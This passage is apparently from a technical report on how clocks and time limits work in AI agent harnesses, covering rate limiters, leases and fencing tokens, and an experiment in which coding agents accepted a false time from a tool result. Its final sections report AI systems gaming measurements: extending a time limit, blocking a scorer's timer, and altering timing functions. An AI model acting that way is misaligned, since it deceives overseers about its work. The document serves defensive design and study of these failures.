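If the refund agent's logical clock is at 7 and it receives a message stamped 12, its clock moves to 13. Anything the agent records afterwards has a higher number than the message, even if its wall clock is a year behind. However, a record with a lower number did not necessarily come first, because agents that have exchanged no messages count independently.

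AEP uses logical time to decide whether information about another agent is too old, when to drop inactive sessions and when to summarize its records. Each author numbers its records in sequence, so two different records signed by the same author with the same number prove that the author broke the rules. A separate local counter schedules routine maintenance. AEP uses physical time only for network deadlines, such as when to give up on an unanswered request.

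This makes the order of records independent of NTP, but a limit measured in events has no fixed duration. Fifty events may take a second on a busy network and a month on a quiet one. AEP's clock therefore could not enforce a five-minute token or ten-minute approval. Wang and colleagues' main experiments measure task performance, privacy leaks and resistance to malicious content, so they provide no direct evidence about the clocks.

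Logical clocks also suit some programs better than others. Weimer suggested a logical clock for apt in 2009, and the reply was that Lamport designed them for distributed processes that are always running, whereas apt runs only when someone starts it.

### Approvals bound to a revision

An approval can become outdated in seconds if what it covers changes. In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) showed this with AI agents working on a shared file. One session read the file and queued a change for approval. A second session then obtained approval for a different change and saved it. When the system released the first session's approval, it checked who was asking, which file and operation the approval covered, and whether the permission was still in force. These checks all passed, so the system overwrote the newer version.

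This happened in the one live run that tested it. Eight runs covered four ways of handling the approval with two model families. Five reached the decision to execute or withhold the change, and only one of those released an approval for a file that had since changed.

The remedy is to record the file's revision number in the approval and compare it with the current number just before the write. In 300 controlled cases, this blocked all 160 outdated approvals and allowed all 140 valid ones, including 100 renewed after the file changed. Without the comparison, all 160 outdated approvals overwrote newer content. In a further 4,000 simulated episodes, the system lost newer changes 1,502 times without the check and never with it, and the check refused no valid approvals. The simulation doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in practice.

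The comparison and the write have to happen as one indivisible step, or another session could change the file between them. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed time limit can't replace the comparison, because a short limit rejects approvals that a person has considered carefully and a long one still allows rapid edits.

For the refund agent, the manager's approval could name revision 6 of the order. If the customer then receives a partial credit, the order moves to revision 7 and the payment service refuses the old approval, whatever its clock shows. But if the order doesn't change, the approval is still valid a year later. A change to the shop's refund policy doesn't invalidate it either, unless the shop withdraws the permission itself. To make the approval lapse after ten minutes, the payment service still needs a trusted clock.

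## Rate limits and leases: Cloudflare's leap second failure and the Redlock dispute

Rate limits and time limits can use a monotonic clock, but many programs have used the wall clock instead. Correcting the wall clock during a measurement can make the elapsed time look longer or shorter than it was, or even negative.

### Two ways to limit a rate

A fixed window counts calls in each calendar minute and resets to zero when the next minute begins. The refund agent's limit of 30 calls a minute could work this way. Even with a perfect clock, the agent could then make 30 calls at 12:00:59 and another 30 at 12:01:00 without breaking the limit.

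A token bucket has no boundary between minutes. The bucket holds units of allowance, which are called tokens but have nothing to do with access tokens. Each call uses one unit, and the bucket refills at a steady rate until it is full. Before each call, the limiter calculates the current level:

new level = the smaller of capacity and (old level + rate × elapsed time)

Suppose the bucket holds at most 60 units and gains one unit a second. An agent with 10 units left has 30 after waiting 20 seconds. In any period of *T* seconds it can make at most about 60 + *T* calls, or 120 in a minute.

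The limiter calculates elapsed time by subtracting the clock reading it stored at the last update from the current one. If the clock jumps forward an hour, the result is 3,600 seconds too long, but the bucket's level still stops at 60. An agent that had just emptied the bucket gets 60 extra calls, the same number it would get from a jump of 12 years.

A backward jump makes the elapsed time negative. If the level is 10 and the clock goes back an hour, the formula gives about −3,590, and the agent cannot make another call for almost an hour. Some programs treat a negative elapsed time as zero. If they then store the new, earlier reading, the bucket starts refilling again immediately. If they keep the old reading, the bucket does not refill until the clock passes that time again, so the agent has only ten calls for the next hour. Other programs stop with an error.

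If the limiter stores the earlier reading, it counts the same hour twice when the clock returns to the right time, and can give the agent another full bucket. A bug report for *x/time/rate*, the rate limiter published by the developers of the Go programming language, describes a similar fault that can occur without a clock error. After each successful call, the limiter stored that call's time reading even if it already had a later one. Programs read the clock before waiting their turn to use the limiter, so on a busy machine an old reading can arrive late. If the limiter has counted up to 12:00:10 and then stores 12:00:09, the next call counts that second again. A user who had set a limit of 200,000 measured about 300,000 and suspected the same cause.

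A clock that runs at double speed adds two units every real second, so the agent can make 7,200 calls an hour instead of 3,600. A single jump allows at most 60 extra calls, but this fault allows another 60 every minute until someone corrects the clock. Ordinary drift is harmless because a crystal that runs 50 parts per million fast allows only about one extra call every five and a half hours. Doubling the speed would take a serious fault or an attacker with control of the clock, such as a malicious hypervisor.

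| Clock fault | Fixed window, 60 calls a minute | Token bucket, capacity 60, one unit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps forward an hour | up to 60 extra calls, once | up to 60 extra calls, once |
| Jumps back an hour | a new allowance or a lockout, depending on whether the program kept the old counts | a lockout, an error or almost no effect, depending on the code |
| Runs at double speed | 120 calls a minute | 120 calls a minute |

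A lockout can be hard to notice. Go's limiter can refuse a call, return the required wait time, or hold the call until a unit is available. Its documentation recommends holding the call for most programs. In that case, an agent locked out for an hour would produce no error and would just seem slow.

### Cloudflare's negative number

On January 1, 2017, a leap second made clocks step back one second, which caused part of Cloudflare's domain name service to fail. Cox (2017) explains in *Proposal* that most computers cannot represent the extra second, 23:59:60, so they repeat 23:59:59. A program might start timing a task at 23:59:59.995, finish ten milliseconds later when the clock reads 23:59:59.005, and calculate that the task took −990 milliseconds.

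Graham-Cumming gives Cloudflare's account of the failure in *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*. The company's name server program, RRDNS, sometimes had to ask one of several internal servers, called resolvers, where to find a customer's server. It chose the resolver at random, with weights that favoured the fastest, based on response times smoothed over many measurements. Responses normally took a few milliseconds, so the leap second made some of the measured times negative. After a few such measurements, the smoothed time became negative too. RRDNS passed it to a Go random number function that stops with an error when its input is negative, and the lookup failed.

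The fault affected only customers whose records point one domain name to another, and only a small number of machines across Cloudflare's 102 data centres. At its peak, it disrupted about 0.2 percent of DNS queries to Cloudflare and caused errors in less than 1 percent of web requests. Engineers learned of the problem after ten minutes, had a fix in the worst-affected data centre by 01:23 UTC, and ended the disruption at 06:45. The one-character fix stopped RRDNS from recording negative times. The clocks had stepped back only once, but the negative times already recorded stayed in memory until the servers restarted.

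Cloudflare noticed the problem quickly because the random number function rejected a negative input. If the function had accepted it, RRDNS might have kept choosing resolvers badly without raising an error.

At the time of the outage, Go provided no way to read a monotonic clock. tsuna (2015) had reported this in *time* more than 14 months earlier. Cox, who helped design Go's time functions in 2011, wrote that they were meant for Google's own servers, whose clocks never step because Google spreads each leap second over 20 hours. Cox admitted "I was wrong" about the hope that other systems would become as reliable.

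Cox also explained that spare machines help little against this kind of fault, because a leap second occurs everywhere at once and all copies of a program can fail together.

Go's existing function for getting the time now reads both the wall clock and the monotonic clock and stores the two readings together. Cox objected to adding a separate function for the monotonic clock because the two functions would behave identically almost all the time, so programmers could easily choose the wrong one and not find out. Subtracting one time from another uses the monotonic readings, so old programs improved without any changes. Cox's survey suggested that about 30 percent of the places where programs read the time did so to measure a duration. The change came in version 1.9, which the Go developers expected to release in August 2017. A time that a program reconstructs from a written date has no monotonic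 reading, so calculations with it still use the wall clock.

### Leases and Redlock

A lease is exclusive permission that expires automatically after a set time. Suppose the shop runs two copies of the refund agent and wants only one at a time to work on an order. Each copy must take a 30-second lease on the order before it starts. If the copy holding the lease crashes, the lease expires and the other copy can take over. A lock without an expiry would block the order until someone removed it.

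Redis is a database that programs often use for short-lived shared data, including leases. If a single Redis server keeps the leases and fails, the leases are lost. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and writes as antirez, designed Redlock to avoid this by using several independent servers, typically five. The documentation of Valkey, a database derived from Redis, describes the steps:

1. The client notes the time.
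2. It asks each server to store a random value under the lease's name for 30 seconds, provided the name is free.
3. It notes the time again. It has the lease only if at least three servers agreed and the request took less than 30 seconds.
4. It subtracts the time this took, plus an allowance for clock drift, from the 30 seconds. The remainder is how long it may work.

antirez's *The Redlock Algorithm* suggests an allowance of 1 to 2 percent. If getting the lease took 0.2 seconds and the allowance is 1 percent, the client has 29.5 seconds.

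In *How to do distributed locking*, Kleppmann (2016) argued that Redlock depends too much on time to be safe where two clients holding the lock at once would do serious harm. For a lease that only prevents duplicated work, such as sending the same email twice, Kleppmann thought one Redis server was enough and five were a waste.

In Kleppmann's first example, client 1 gets the lease from servers A, B and C but cannot reach D and E. The clock on C then jumps forward, so C treats the lease as expired. Client 2 gets the lease from C, D and E, and both clients now have a majority.

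One wrong clock is enough here only because client 1 had the smallest possible majority. If it had obtained the lease from all five servers, three clocks would have had to jump. But clocks that follow the same time source may well jump together, as those on Cloudflare's machines did at the leap second.

The other problem arises even if every clock is correct. Client 1 gets a lease and then stops running, for example because its language runtime has paused it to free memory. Such pauses have occasionally lasted minutes. The lease expires and client 2 takes it. Client 1 then resumes as if no time had passed and writes to the same file. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't solve this, because the pause can come between the check and the write. A slow network has the same effect, and Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

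### The fencing token

Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases each time the lock service grants a lease. The client includes its token with every request, and the protected resource rejects any request whose token is lower than the highest it has received. For example, client 1 gets token 33 and pauses until its lease expires. Client 2 then gets token 34 and writes to the file. When client 1 resumes and tries to write with token 33, the file server rejects the request. Clock jumps and pauses don't affect the order of the tokens.

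If client 2 has read the file but not yet written to it, the file server may not have received 34 and could still accept the late write with 33. Client 2 would then overwrite that change without knowing about it. Kleppmann therefore wants clients to send the number with every access, including reads, so that the server refuses 33 once client 2 has read the file with 34.

Redlock has no such number. Its random values show which client made a request but not which lease came later, and Kleppmann thought that reliably generating an increasing number across five servers would probably require a consensus algorithm. These algorithms let several machines agree on a result. They use time only to decide when to stop waiting, so a wrong clock can slow them down but can't cause two clients to hold the same lease.

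### Sanfilippo's reply

antirez (2016) replied the next day. Redlock doesn't need clocks that agree on the date, only clocks that run at about the same speed. If one server counts five seconds as 4.5 and another as 5.5, a 30-second lease with a suitable allowance still works. Administrators can avoid jumps by leaving the clocks alone and using time software that makes gradual corrections. Sanfilippo accepted that Redis should use a monotonic clock and promised to make the change within weeks.

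Sanfilippo's reply also corrected one of Kleppmann's examples, in which client 1 pauses while the servers' answers are on their way and the lease expires before it reads them. Redlock checks the time again after receiving the answers, so client 1 would discover that the lease had expired. A pause after that check is still dangerous, but both writers recognized that this is true of every lock that expires.

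Sanfilippo mainly objected that fencing assumes the resource can reject conflicting requests. If it can, the client may not need a strong lock. People often use locks because the resource has no such protection, for example when a program moves a physical object or calls another company's service. If the resource can make a simple comparison, Redlock's random value is enough, because the client can write its value to the resource before starting and make its change only if the value is still there.

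Kleppmann acknowledged that the reply made some good points but stood by his conclusions. The later documentation supports him on clock jumps. Valkey's page warns that expiry does not use a monotonic clock and that a shift in the wall clock may give several clients the same lease, though a notice on the page says it is under review and probably contains errors. Redis' *EXPIRE* likewise says that a key set to last 1,000 seconds expires immediately if the computer's clock is then moved forward by 2,000 seconds. Redis stores each expiry as a date so that time continues to count while the server is off. A monotonic clock alone could not do this, which may be why the promised change is hard to make.

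The two sides have moved closer on fencing. Valkey's documentation recommends it, and antirez's current page advises it for critical applications, while suggesting consensus systems where absolute correctness matters. Several products offer fencing. Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!* describes a lock named after Kleppmann's proposal and stresses that every component has to take part. Redisson's *Locks and synchronizers*, documentation for a Redis client library, lists several kinds of lock, only some of which supply a fencing token, so a developer can easily pick one without it.

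Sanfilippo's objection still applies to agents that act through outside services. The shop can make its own payment service check a number, just as it can make the service check the revision in an approval, but it can't make a courier company do so. If a paused agent resumes and books a second collection, only the courier could have refused the booking.

### Whose clock measures an agent's limits

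Redis and Go are general-purpose software, so their documentation shows which clock a harness built with them would use, but not what any particular agent product does. The table applies this documentation to the refund agent.

| Limit | Where the shop keeps it | Clock that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per minute | memory of a harness written in Go | harness's monotonic clock |
| Calls per minute | counter in Redis, shared by several harnesses | Redis server's wall clock |
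| Spending per day | payment service's accounts | payment service's wall clock |
| Time allowed for a task | timer in a running Go program | harness's monotonic clock |
| Time allowed for a task | deadline saved as a date | wall clock of the machine that reads it |
| Longest silence from a supervisor | timer in a harness written in Go | harness's monotonic clock |

A shared counter in Redis can expire too early or too late if the server's clock jumps. Suppose the counter limits an agent to 30 calls a minute. If the clock jumps forward by more than a minute, the count disappears and the agent can make up to 30 extra calls. If the clock goes back an hour, the counter lasts an hour longer, and an agent that has used its 30 calls has to wait. Kleppmann considers request counters a good use for Redis because losing one occasionally does little harm. That is reasonable for most tool calls, but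 less so if each call pays out money.

A daily spending cap depends on the date, so it has to use a wall clock. Suppose the refund agent may pay out $1,000 a day and has spent it all by 15:00. If the payment service's clock jumps forward nine hours, a new day begins and the agent can spend another $1,000. When someone corrects the clock, the date changes back. A program that resets the total at every change of date would then allow a third $1,000, but one that keeps a separate total for each date would not, because the agent has already used that day's budget. An additional cap on the whole task, with no time period, would limit the loss regardless of clock errors.

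Task time limits are safer when a running program measures them. Cox notes that in early versions of Go, a program told to sleep for one minute would sleep for 61 minutes if the wall clock went back an hour during the sleep. Go fixed this before the Cloudflare outage. The problem returns if the harness saves the deadline to keep it across restarts. A two-hour task that starts at 12:00 has a deadline of 14:00, and if the clock is an hour slow when the harness restarts, the task can continue until 15:00.

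A heartbeat is a regular message showing that the sender is still working. The shop's supervisor program could send one to the harness every ten seconds, and the harness could stop the agent after 30 seconds of silence. The heartbeat then works like a lease on running the agent. Silence doesn't prove that the supervisor has failed. Kleppmann calls timeouts "just a guess that something is wrong". A 90-second network delay like GitHub's would make the harness fail closed, stopping a healthy agent and losing the shop some working time.

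Late heartbeats are more dangerous than missing ones. If the harness counts 30 seconds from each heartbeat's arrival and the last one takes 90 seconds to arrive, the agent can keep running for two minutes after the supervisor sent that heartbeat. To avoid this, the harness can send the supervisor a nonce, as in remote attestation, and count from when it sent the nonce instead of when the answer arrived. The agent then stops within 30 seconds of the supervisor's last answer, however slow the network is. Redlock likewise counts a lease from before the client's first request.

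In some systems, each agent sends heartbeats to a supervisor, which starts a replacement if they stop. The old agent may only be paused or disconnected, so both agents may work on the same order. A fencing token prevents the old agent from paying a refund if the payment service has already received the replacement's higher-numbered token.

A payment request can also arrive after the 30 seconds have run out, because the harness paused or sent it just before the deadline. If the supervisor is still working, it can block the request by raising the lowest number that the payment service accepts, which doesn't depend on a clock. If the supervisor has failed, the shop has to rely on the harness's timer.

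## What coding agents accept as the current time

A harness can enforce a time limit with its own timer, but the language model inside the agent has no clock and gets the date from text. Developers leave some decisions that depend on the date to the model, such as whether a certificate needs renewing or whether a ban on new releases has ended. If the text gives a false date, the model may decide wrongly even if every clock is right.

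### How the date reaches a model

The software around a model often adds the current date to its input without telling the user. According to *Dating the Model* (2026), the default templates for Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, two openly available models, insert the date above the developer's instructions. Companies that host models also add the date. In one test through OpenRouter, one such company, a model with no instructions, tools or internet access still gave the current date and attributed it to the context it had received. The study is mainly about benchmarks, where the hidden date changes the prompts every day even when researchers try to keep them fixed.

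An inserted date is copied from a clock, so it can be wrong if the clock was wrong, and it does not advance. If a harness adds the date only when a session starts, an agent that works past midnight still has yesterday's date in its input. To get the current time, the agent has to run a command or call a tool, which also returns the time as text.

Li, Huang and colleagues, in *Ring-0 by Default*, point out that anyone who can place text in a model's instructions or in a tool's result can therefore supply the date. They identify three kinds of decision that depend on it:

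- whether a credential or certificate is still valid, since a false date can make an expired one look current
- whether a rule allows an action yet, for example during a change freeze, a period in which a company forbids new software releases
- in what order events happened, which matters to anyone who later reads the agent's record

They found this problem by comparing agents with a textbook list of 116 operating system mechanisms. Four of the mechanisms concern time, and only scheduled tasks had a full equivalent in agents. Agents had time limits on individual tool calls but no timeout of their own, and they had no time base in common with other agents. They replace the fourth mechanism, the system clock, with a date in text. Existing classifications of attacks on agents had no category for time.

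### The test on three coding agents

Li and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, coding agents that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. All three used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, so differences between models could not affect the comparison. Each run started in a fresh container, an isolated environment on the host computer, with no route to the internet. No one was present to answer the agents' questions.

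In the first test, a note in a file gave a false date. Three agents each did two tasks five times, for a total of 30 runs. One task involved renewing a certificate and the other a change freeze. In the second test, a tool returned a false time, and in a control test, the same kind of tool returned the true time. The second test and the control each had 15 runs, five per agent.

| Time given to the agent | Where it appeared | Runs | Result |
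|---|---|---|---|
| False | note in a file | 30 | no decision changed |
| False | tool result | 15 | accepted in all 15 |
| True | tool result | 15 | correct date used in all 15 |

The note failed because the agents checked it against the machine's clock, using the `date` command, and relied on the clock instead. The software did not require this check. An agent that could not run commands would have had no clock to consult, and a model that did not run the command might have accepted the note.

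The output of `date` is a tool result, so the agents seem to have shown the same habit of trusting a tool that reports the time in both tests. This protected them when the tool was right and the note was wrong, but not when the tool was wrong. In the second test, they accepted the tool's answer without comparing it with another source, a weakness they share with an NTP client that has only one server.

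### What 15 out of 15 can support

A result of 15 out of 15 does not prove that agents always accept a false time from a tool. Li and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of rates that would fit a small number of trials. If all *n* runs have the same outcome, the lower end of the 95 percent interval is

*n* / (*n* + 3.84)

For the five runs of a single agent, this gives a lower limit of 57 percent for the true acceptance rate. For all 15 runs it gives about 80 percent, but that figure is valid only if the runs are alike, and they came from three different products. For the 30 runs with a note, the same method gives an upper limit of about 11 percent for the rate at which a false note changes a decision.

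The two tests also measured different things. The note test recorded whether the agent decided differently about the certificate or the freeze, while the reported result of the tool test is that the agent accepted the false time. The tool test is therefore good evidence that a false time can enter an agent's reasoning, but weaker evidence of how often it would lead to a harmful action.

Neither test shows how other models would behave. A case from July 2026 suggests that models can interpret the same dates very differently. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, argued that a software maintainer whose GitHub account it had found was simulated. One of its reasons was that GitHub and other sources all showed dates in mid-2026, matching the clock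 in its test environment, which it took as a sign of a carefully built simulation.

The investigators reject this argument because a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against a simulation. The argument was uncommon, listed at 1 percent. But when they later replayed information from the original incident and asked several models to find out whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 answered in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while other models often answered that the maintainer was real. NTP clients trust the time more when independent sources agree, but Mythos 5 treated agreement as a reason to doubt that the sources were real. Giving a model more clocks to compare therefore does not guarantee a better decision.

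### How urgent the problem is

Li and colleagues write that time "is not the most urgent agent threat", and they put a trusted clock in the lowest of three priority groups. They rank problems by how many missing or altered mechanisms each one covers, so the ranking does not measure how much harm a false date could cause.

Their judgement is reasonable for the coding agents they tested. The easiest attack, a false date in a note, did not work. Someone who controls a tool's result can mislead the agent about many things besides the time, and could still do most of this if only the date were protected.

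The problem is more serious for an agent that cannot run commands, because it has no second source for the time. It also matters more if the model alone decides when a costly or irreversible action may go ahead. Even without an attacker, a tool could return a wrong date because its server's clock is wrong, as the Naval Observatory's time servers did in 2012.

### A deceived model and a wrong clock

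A model that has the wrong time is a different problem from an enforcement system with a wrong clock. Suppose a tool gives the refund agent a time of 12:03 when the true time is 12:20, and the agent accepts it. The agent may try to use a token that expired at 12:05, but the payment service checks the token against its own correct clock and refuses it. If the payment service's clock is 17 minutes slow instead, the service accepts the token even if the model has the right time.

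The table compares the two faults for several checks. It assumes that the model does not read the enforcing machine's clock.

| Check | What compares the times | Model believes a false time | Enforcing machine's clock is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry of the refund agent's token | payment service | service still decides correctly | service may accept an expired token |
| Age of the manager's approval | harness | harness still decides correctly | harness may accept an old approval |
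| Change freeze written in the agent's instructions | model | agent may release software too early | no effect |
| Change freeze enforced by the release system | release system | system blocks an early release | system may allow an early release |

The last two rows contain the same rule. A false date in the model's input can defeat the rule if it exists only as an instruction. If the release system enforces it, the rule depends on that system's clock rather than on what the model believes the date is.

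Li and colleagues propose that the harness supply the time through a channel the model cannot override, and that software outside the model perform time-dependent checks. Supplying the time would help the model plan, for example by showing it that the freeze has two hours left. This would not be enough by itself, because the model could still accept a different time from a tool. The external checks prevent the action whichever time the model accepts.

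For a change freeze, the harness would store the freeze's end date and identify the tool calls that release software. Before each such call, it would read its clock and refuse the call if the freeze was still in force. The check has to cover every route to a release, including commands the agent types directly. Someone also has to turn the rule into a date and a list of actions, which is simple for a freeze that ends at 18:00 on Friday but harder for an instruction such as "use recent prices", so the model would still have to interpret some rules.

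The harness also needs a trustworthy clock. Li and colleagues recommend authenticated time synchronization and a monotonic clock that the agent cannot change. The synchronization supplies the date, which a monotonic clock does not provide, but it helps only if the agent has no administrator rights over the host.

### Timestamps in the agent's record

The third kind of decision depends on the agent's transcript, the file that records its instructions, tool calls and results. An investigator may use it to work out whether an agent released software before or after someone lifted a freeze. The transcript's timestamps followed the system clock in all 15 runs in which they were checked.

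A false time from a tool therefore does not change the recorded order of events. It could help an investigator, because the false time would appear in the record beside a different timestamp. A harness could make the same comparison during a run and raise an alarm if the two times differed by more than a few minutes. This would work only for tools that are supposed to report the current time, since files and web pages contain many dates that are correct but old.

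The timestamps are still only as reliable as the system clock. If that clock jumps back during a run, later events can appear to have happened before earlier ones. Records from agents on different machines may also contradict each other, as the server records did in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues.

Li and colleagues add that an agent can change the recorded order by rewriting its transcript. A correct clock does not prevent this. The usual protection is to send each entry to a separate log that the agent cannot edit, and to have the receiving machine add its own timestamp. An investigator can then compare the two times, although network delay may explain a small difference.

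### Agents that alter time limits and measurements

In the experiments above, someone else gave the agent a false time. Public reports from research and performance tests also describe AI systems changing a time limit or distorting a measurement while working on a task. None describes an agent changing a system clock to keep an expired credential working.

*The AI Scientist* (2024), Sakana AI's report on a system that carries out machine learning research, describes an early example. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This shows why a time limit should not be stored where the agent can edit it. It is not evidence that the system intended to escape control, because its work included editing experiment code.

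*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a clearer case. OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast program, but it prevented the scoring software from measuring the program's real running time. METR then asked the model ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time, so a misunderstanding does not seem to explain the behaviour.

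METR found cheating of any kind, not just with time, in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common in another set, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program. On one task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. METR noted that people taking its tests had occasionally failed to start their clocks on time.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up GPU programs, reports that agents altered timing functions and hid work from the timer. Its test software now checks for both, and a person reviews any program before it becomes a new baseline.

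These cases show that even with a trusted, correct clock, a measurement can be false if the agent's code can influence when it starts and stops. The same applies to a task time limit, where the harness itself has to record the start time and end the task, even if the agent cannot set the clock.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which agents submit their programs to a separate judge, which runs and times them, so an agent cannot report its own result. The judge also flags suspicious programs, including those that read timers or deliberately wait. People inspected 54 of the 10,633 graded submissions.

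One agent tried to use the judge's accurate measurements to learn hidden test settings. It gained nothing because the final test used different hidden inputs. Budanaz and colleagues limit what agents can learn by returning only a speed score, never the program's output.
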